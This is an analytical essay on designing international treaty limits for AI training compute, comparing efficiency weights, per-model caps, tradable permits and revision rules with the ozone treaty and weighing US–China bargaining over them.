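Even if inspectors could measure every efficiency multiplier exactly, a treaty would still have to add the weighted amounts together, and it is not obvious that the sum would mean anything. The sum is meaningful for ozone depletion because long-lived gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so two tonnes of CFC-12 do the same damage whether one factory emits both or two factories on different continents emit one each. Ten training runs in ten data centres, however, produce ten separate models rather than one model trained with their combined computing power.

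### One large run or ten smaller ones

A published scaling law gives an idea of the difference. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of old training runs from a graph in the paper behind the Chinchilla rule, and fitted this curve to 240 of them:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The formula in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) implies that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.3658 ÷ (0.3478 + 0.3658), or 0.51. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.3 times as large and is trained on about 3.1 times as many tokens.

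| | FLOP per run | Parameters | Tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 |
| Each of ten runs | 10²⁵ | 0.31 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 |

Both rows add up to 10²⁶ FLOP. The large run's loss is 0.063 above the unavoidable 1.8172, a third less than the 0.095 for each small run. On this curve, even a hundred separate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would not produce a model with a loss of 1.880. The original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty, puts the difference at 30%, so the result doesn't depend much on which fit is right. Both results are long extrapolations, though, since the largest of the old runs used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

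By the average gain from compute in the 2025 benchmark study, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. That is more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so even a drop of 0.03 in loss may matter.

The single run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute in total as the ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on how much training compute a harmful ability requires. If the ability appears only above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the large model has it and the ten small ones don't. If it appears at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten developers who each have it may well be worse than one, because any of them could misuse it or let it leak.

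### When separate runs do add up

Ten runs can still contribute to one result, most simply by training a single model in instalments. A developer trains the model with 10²⁵ FLOP, saves it, and resumes the next month with another 10²⁵. After ten instalments, the developer has roughly a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Christoph lists this kind of splitting among the problems a permit system would face.

A shortage of text could even make separate runs the better choice. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave their models only 200 million tokens, to imitate a future in which developers have plenty of chips but too little data. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it fitted its training text too closely. Better settings fixed this, but the researchers estimated that even an infinitely large model would not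 get its loss below 3.43. They achieved a lower loss by training three models of 300 million parameters separately and averaging their predictions. They also distilled eight such models into a single model of 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement. Their curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text, but frontier developers train on trillions of tokens.

Running a model comes closest to the ozone case, because ten times as many copies can answer ten times as many questions or send ten times as many fraudulent messages. For a single hard task, the effect of adding copies levels off. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 63% chance rather than 100%.

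Research results are the hardest case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a large, regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the compute threshold. The large model's compute clearly contributed to the new one. They ask how anyone would decide how much it contributed, and I doubt that adding up operations could ever answer that question.

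### A total, a limit per model, or both

A national total of 10²⁶ FLOP with no other rule would allow a country to spend it all on one model. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per model with no national total would allow a thousand models of that size and any number of experiments to find better methods. With both rules, a country could train at most ten models of the largest permitted size.

Treaty drafters have mostly proposed limits on individual training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits suit their concern, which is a single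 system far more capable than people. To stop better methods from undermining the limits, they would directly restrict research into those methods.

For domestic regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer something closer to a total. They would apply rules to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes some level, because a threshold for each model misses small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. Companies above that level would face oversight but no cap on what they could train.

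A treaty that limited both a country's total computing and the computing used for any one model would need to count the same operations in two ways. For the national total, inspectors would count each operation once, when a chip performs it. For the limit on a model, they would count every operation that went into it, including those from earlier instalments of training, teacher models and any separately trained models whose predictions it averages.

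Suppose a country trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into five students, using 10²⁴ FLOP for each. The national total is 1.05 × 10²⁶. Each student counts as 1.01 × 10²⁶ against the per-model limit, because the teacher's compute is included. This probably overstates the student's ability, but it stops a developer from passing off a distilled model as a small one. The EU already does something similar. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the original model's compute counts when a company distils it. If inspectors added together the per-model figures for all six models, they would get 6.05 × 10²⁶, nearly six times the compute actually used.

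Keeping two counts also settles whether to include computing lost when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. The lost computing belongs in the national total but not in the model's count, because the model learned nothing from it. Keeping two counts doesn't settle how to treat models that keep learning while people use them, since the same operations would then be both training and use.

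### Possible controlled groups

Nobody seems to have published a division of AI compute into groups like those for CFCs and halons. The groups below are hypothetical.

| Group | What the treaty would add up | Extra limit |
|---|---|---|
| General training | FLOP × efficiency multiplier | Effective compute behind any one model |
| Biological-sequence training | FLOP on sequence data | Access to sensitive data; tests of the finished model |
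| Post-training | FLOP spent on existing models | FLOP per model, with retesting |
| Running models | FLOP × a weight for the model's capability | Computing speed available to one user or project |

The strongest reason to separate running models from training them is the amount of computing involved. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on an average query, and that OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If training and use shared one limit at equal weights, a company could free 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run by suspending a service of that size for 50 days. *Keep the Future Human* likewise pairs its cap on training with a limit on the rate of computation.

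Post-training needs its own group because its value depends on the model it improves. If 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning makes a 10²⁵ FLOP model perform like one trained with ten times the compute, it adds 9 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, so each fine-tuning operation is worth 900 operations of general training. If the same fine-tuning gives a 10²⁴ FLOP model the same tenfold gain, each operation is worth only 90. No fixed exchange rate with general training could be right for both models. Scher and colleagues also set a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, and they count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

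For biological training, the published thresholds imply weights anywhere from 1 to 1,000, which is reason enough to forbid exchanges with the general group.

### An exchange with a wrong weight

Suppose an ordinary recipe in the general-training group has a weight of 1 and an efficient one has a weight of 4. A country has a limit of 10²⁶ weighted FLOP and uses all of it on ordinary training. It then replaces 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training with 10²⁵ FLOP of training with the efficient recipe. The table shows this exchange and a complete switch to the efficient recipe, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

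| Ordinary training | Efficient training | Weighted total | Effective compute if the true multiplier is 8 | Effective compute if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

The extra effective compute equals the weighted amount exchanged × (true multiplier ÷ listed weight − 1). If risk rises in proportion to effective compute, a listed weight that is half the true multiplier lets the country double its risk while staying at its limit.

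Errors in the weights will not cancel out under free exchange, because developers can choose the recipes whose weights are too low. If a treaty lists three recipes at 4 and their true multipliers are 2, 4 and 8, any developer who can tell them apart will use the third. Chemical companies had less reason to look for such errors, since no customer was paying for ozone loss, whereas AI developers want what the weight is supposed to measure. Drafters can sometimes remove this choice. For example, when chips use numbers of different lengths, Scher and colleagues count either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

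The errors could be much larger than twofold. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the usual curve to each, and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard fitting procedure had not found the best curve. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

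Some of this error might cancel in a multiplier, which compares two curves, but it could also compound. If a treaty set a weight at the geometric midpoint of a 14-fold range, the true value could be 3.7 times as high, and a country that switched completely would then have 3.7 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP under a limit of 10²⁶. Mlodozeniec and Frei also give a method for finding guaranteed bounds on the predictions of all the near-best curves. Inspectors could set the weight from the more cautious bound, but the guarantee holds only if loss follows the assumed kind of curve.

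### Proposals for tradable permits

Only a few people have proposed tradable permits for AI compute, and none of their proposals sets exchange rates between groups. Only Christoph's has risk weights. He argues that a market would direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses and find the cheapest way to comply, and that the weights would give companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards. Money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in poorer countries. He also warns that Europe's carbon market began with too many permits, and that compute is not itself a harm.

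Bornstein and Bedi have different aims, which are to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. They would cover only the running of models, because they think a cap on development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Each company would receive free allowances according to

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the company's recent number of operations, the benchmark is a standard amount of power per operation, and regulators can adjust the last factor for each company. A company with more efficient chips could sell what it didn't need.

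This would make a poor model for a safety treaty. A company that runs more operations receives more allowances later, so the total can keep growing. Efficient chips also let a company perform more operations with the same allowance, whereas an efficiency weight would let it perform fewer. In the paper's proof that trading reduces computing, the number of allowances does not affect the result. The reduction comes entirely from the allowance price, which the model takes as given, so a tax at the same rate would reduce computing by the same amount.

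The largest scheme is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers present as a recommendation. Under the plan, as quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States, China and other countries would limit growth in their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year. Governments would auction permits, which buyers could trade freely. In 2032 the American cap would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. The scheme is meant to slow an AI-driven industrial boom and share the proceeds through a dividend to every citizen. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likens it to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The paper finds the tax relatively hard to evade, because companies pay before they build, but notes that ownership stays concentrated.

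### Cheaper cuts and larger runs

Exchange would lower the cost of a limit as well as make it easier to accept. Suppose two developers must cut 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them. One loses $50 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP it gives up, and the other loses $200 million. Equal cuts would cost $250 million. If the first developer makes the whole cut and the second pays it $100 million, the total cost falls to $100 million and both are better off.

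Unlike in a carbon market, it matters a great deal who buys compute permits. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but if ten developers hold permits for 10²⁵ FLOP each, one of them can buy the other nine permits and train the model with a loss of 1.880. Customers tend to prefer the best model available, so the ten permits are probably worth more together than apart, and trading would push towards the single large run. Saving permits has the same effect. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for later years, which is fairly harmless for running models. In training, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a year could save its allowance for a decade and then use it all in one run.

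A limit on the effective compute behind each model would prevent this and keep most of the savings from trade. In the two-developer example, a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ per model would still allow the cheaper cut. The limit would cost more for developers whose most valuable project is the large run, but the treaty is meant to prevent that run.

A softer alternative is a weight that rises with training compute. If a model trained with C effective FLOP counted as C × (C ÷ 10²⁵), a model at 10²⁵ would count as 10²⁵, and one at 10²⁶ would count as 10²⁷. A country with an allowance of 10²⁶ could then train ten models at 10²⁵ or a single one at about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Countries could still train larger models if they could transfer allowances, as they can for ozone-depleting chemicals. Four allies that pooled their allowances could train one at about 6.3 × 10²⁵, so a treaty that allowed transfers would still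 need a fixed limit per model.

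## Proposals and bargaining analysis: whether rival states could agree on AI weights and revise them

Any limit on training compute, whether national or per model, loosens as methods improve. People who draft AI agreements know this but have not used weights to address it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest drafts. The table compares it with three later proposals, and all four count raw FLOP.

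| Proposal | Response to better algorithms | Who changes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Lower the limit | A conference at least once a year, later an agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Revise the threshold, perhaps adding other measures | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Restrict research, allow only approved techniques, lower the limit if necessary | A technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
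| Finke | None, since the paper covers only when to raise the limit | A new organisation proposes conditions and the parties agree to them |

Miotti would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The draft calls these thresholds imperfect proxies and predicts that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but it gives no rate or formula for lowering the thresholds. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train with 16 bits or fewer, so much of their computation would not count if the definition were read literally.

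Scholefield and colleagues come closest to permitting weights. They would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decide how to calculate the threshold and where to set it. But their list of provisions doesn't include a voting rule for settling disagreements between institutes.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a list kept by a technical body. In effect, every approved technique would have a weight of one. The drafters would prefer to limit capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They set their 10²⁴ limit low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. They also cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A single discovery could therefore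 use up much of the buffer.

Finke would keep the limit in place for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise it. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 243-fold in that time, so the limit would in effect become far looser before anyone had met a condition for loosening it.

Drafters also disagree about the compute threshold for banning training outright. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That thousandfold gap equals more than six years of progress at 3× a year, and it is larger than most of the likely errors in an efficiency weight.

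### Who would pay for each weight

Which country gains or loses depends on the form of the limit as well as the weight. Suppose country A has an efficiency multiplier of 4 and enough chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year, while country B has a multiplier of 2 and enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The table shows what each could do under different limits, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Limit | A's compute | B's compute | A's effective compute | B's effective compute |
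|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 raw unit each | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 weighted units each | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of each country's own base-year total, weighted or raw | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

An equal limit on raw computing power removes country A's advantage in chips but not its advantage in methods, while an equal limit on weighted computing power removes both. If each country instead halves its own total, the weights cancel out and A stays ten times ahead.

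Under percentage limits, weights start to matter after the base year, because they then penalise the country whose methods improve faster. If B raised its multiplier to 4, a weighted limit would cut its compute from 0.5 to 0.25, while a raw limit would let it keep the whole gain. A country that expects to catch up therefore has good reason to prefer raw compute.

A capability weight on running models would burden whoever has the best ones. If A's model had a weight of 2 and B's a weight of 1, equal limits would let A use only half as much computing power as B to serve its customers.

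The United States has more chips than China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. American models are also more capable, with a lead of about seven months on the figure Finke uses. Equal raw limits would therefore require the United States to give up more than China, and so would capability weights. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed agreement.

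It is less clear whether an efficiency weight would hurt the United States or China more. Suppose the compute in leading training runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. A seven-month American lead then means about 4.3 times as much effective compute. If the best American model took ten times as much actual compute as the best Chinese one, China would be getting more from each operation, and the weight would fall more heavily on China. If it took only twice as much, the weight would fall more heavily on the United States. The weight would fall equally on both at a ratio of about 4.3, or about 8.6 if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Outsiders cannot tell which side the weight would hurt more, because developers in both countries keep their training compute secret. Each government may know its own side's methods, though, and pushing hard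 for an efficiency weight would suggest that those methods were ordinary.

Distillation complicates the comparison. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. One US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

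Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on the outputs of an American model that took 10²⁶, and the result matches an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. A raw count would give the Chinese model either 10²⁴ or about 10²⁶, depending on whether the treaty includes the compute used to train the American model. China would want the lower figure and the United States the higher one. To apply the higher figure, inspectors would have to prove that the distillation took place. An efficiency weight has the advantage of counting effective compute, which is 2 × 10²⁵ however the company obtained the ability, although China might still object that a technique it considers normal was using up its allowance.

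The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that rivals will look closely at who benefits from an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. One of them attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, to a Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance. China could make the same objection to any AI limit set as a percentage of past compute.

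Equal limits might be fairer but less stable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real capabilities. Still, the result gives the leader a reason beyond self-interest to resist parity in chips.

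### Four ways to revise the numbers

The ozone treaty's scientists publish a full assessment every four years, and the notice periods before and after a vote normally add at least another year before a new weight takes effect. This delay hardly mattered for CFC-113, whose effect on the ozone layer stayed the same while scientists refined their estimates. It would matter more for AI, because efficiency itself changes. If efficiency grows 3× a year, it doubles in less than eight months and rises 81-fold in the four years between assessments. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, it rises 10,000-fold over the same period.

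An AI treaty could freeze its weights and limits, change them on a preset schedule, let a scientific panel propose changes for a vote, or update them automatically by a formula. The table compares these rules for a limit on raw compute. It shows effective compute at the limit three years after signing, relative to its level at signing.

| Rule | Efficiency grows 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
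|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen limit | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Limit falls threefold every year | 0.3 | 1 | 37 |
| Panel and vote, a year behind the evidence | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Automatic formula, three months behind | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The last two rows assume perfect measurement and no political obstruction, which is generous to both rules.

Freezing the table of weights would have the same fault as freezing the limit, because the table would have no entry for techniques invented after the agreement was signed. Unless unlisted techniques had a high default weight, nearly every new one would loosen the agreement. The ozone treaty's errors were less one-sided, because some swaps of one chemical for another at an outdated ratio helped the ozone layer.

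A preset schedule needs no new evidence, and companies can plan around it, but the drafters must guess the rate. If they chose 3× and the true rate was 2×, the limit after three years would be more than three times too strict. If the true rate was 10×, the schedule would still remove most of the loosening.

A scientific panel could correct such a guess. The United States and China might find this kind of cooperation easier than others. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down. The Würzburg modellers supplied usable ozone weights within weeks, but they did not decide what burden those weights would place on anyone. Governments would still have to vote on an AI panel's advice. Yearly meetings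 like Miotti's may be too infrequent for this. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler favour revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

An automatic rule could use a formula such as

new limit = old limit × (compute now needed for a fixed test score ÷ compute needed at the last update)

If reaching the score took 10²⁴ FLOP in January and 7 × 10²³ FLOP in April, the limit would fall by 30%. AI Futures Project has a similar plan to adjust US compute-allocation rules by a capability index. The formula needs results from many well-documented training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues could supply them, because it would require developers to submit code, data and an estimate of operations for every run above 10²² FLOP, and would let the technical body test the models.

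But any developer that revealed a better method would lower everyone's limit, including its own, so it would have a reason to keep the method out of reported runs. A change in the tests could also move the limit even if no model had changed, just as METR's January 2026 revision moved time horizons.

### When AI does the research

All these rules become harder to run if AI speeds up the search for better methods. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure, humans supervised the work, and leading a quarter of the research does not mean producing a quarter of the gains. The upward trend is still a problem for drafters, because if AI doubled the pace of progress, 3× a year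 would become 9×, and under a schedule written for 3×, the limit would loosen threefold every year.

According to a report from the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that those companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace such research through international coordination. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

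Faster research would also weaken the main alternative to revising the numbers, which is to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would verify their research limits partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. This is plausible while the relevant researchers number in the thousands. *The Closing Window* warns that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so a small group of chips outside the monitored sites might be enough to keep looking for better methods. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because states cannot withdraw a method that people already know.

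### How a revision can put a compliant state in breach

Suppose a country may use 10²⁶ weighted FLOP a year. It starts a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a recipe that has a weight of 2, so the run would use its whole allowance. Halfway through, the parties raise the weight to 4. The completed half now counts as 10²⁶ weighted FLOP, so the country must abandon the run or break the limit, even though it has done only what it declared.

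If the run had already finished, the country could not undo the excess. Deleting the model would not help, because other states could hardly verify that every copy was gone, as *The Closing Window* points out. The country could compensate by training less the following year, but it would still have the model.

The parties could avoid this by giving each run the weight in force on the day it starts. Developers would then rush to start large runs before a higher weight took effect, and might extend an old run for years to keep its weight. The rule would therefore need a time limit on each run, say six months, and a short notice period for new weights. A new weight causes less trouble for computing power used to run models, because a company can reduce its service within days.

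The draft by Scher and colleagues would let countries respond to dangerous violations with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. No major power would let a majority of other states change a number that could trigger such responses. The draft gives the United States and China each a veto, whereas Article 2(9) of the ozone treaty allows a two-thirds vote to bind a reluctant party.

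When each party has a veto, the effect of a veto depends on what happens if they cannot agree. Suppose an American company discovers a method that needs a tenth of the compute, and the head of the technical body cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP as an emergency measure. Under the draft, the cut lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it, so the country with the new method can restore the old limit by refusing. Under a falling schedule, the limit would keep dropping unless both countries agreed to stop it, so either country could keep the stricter rule in place with a veto. Under Finke's proposal, by contrast, parties that cannot agree on conditions after five years may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

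Disputes over the weights could therefore do more damage than errors in them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the breakdown of a US–China deal as a bigger and more neglected danger than a secret project. Arguing over a weight every few months would give the parties many occasions to withdraw.

### A rough weight or a falling raw limit

Supporters of a crude weight can point out that a limit on raw compute also applies a weight, since it treats every method as if its multiplier were one. For an unusually efficient method, a rough guess may be much closer to the true multiplier. If the true multiplier is 8, a raw limit lets a developer using that method train with eight times the intended effective compute, while a weight of 3 reduces this to about 2.7 times. Lowering the raw limit would also restrict that developer, but it would restrict everyone else just as much.

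The weights could be useful without being accurate. The ozone treaty worked even though its ratio between CFC-12 and CFC-113 was wrong, and the members of CoCom and Wassenaar used rough weights for computers for decades, though mostly to restrict other countries. A table of three or four weights might also need fewer revisions than the limit. If American and Chinese methods improved at the same pace, the limit would have to fall, but the ratios between the weights could stay the same.

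A raw limit that falls every year is easier to check, and each reduction cuts every party's limit by the same proportion. Neither side has to reveal its methods or accept that a rival's operations count for less than its own. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring determines how long an agreement can last. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so each month a secret project could reach the frontier faster and the two countries need more monitoring to deter one. In the main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan does not model weights, but auditing a secret training method would surely cost more than counting operations.

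Openness could also remove much of the need for weights. Under AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would make their AI research transparent during a pause. Once everyone knew the best methods, developers would differ less in efficiency, so a single limit on unweighted computing power would suit them all better. The leader would have to give its methods away, though in Gan's analysis the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas even without a transparency rule.

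Below about 10²² FLOP, however, a country could no longer show that it was keeping to the falling limit. The largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, can perform that much computation in about a week. The 10²⁴ limit would reach that level in a little over four years if it dropped threefold a year, or in two years if it dropped tenfold a year. Weights would not solve this problem, because inspectors cannot apply them to runs they never see.

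For a first agreement between the United States and China, a falling limit on raw computing power looks better than a weighted one, preferably on a preset schedule that continues unless both countries agree to change it. The case for a crude weight would be stronger if inspectors could already read the training code, as they could for larger runs under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The weight would then add little work for inspectors, and it could replace the outright ban on unlisted techniques. A developer with a new method could use it in a smaller run instead of hiding it or giving it up.
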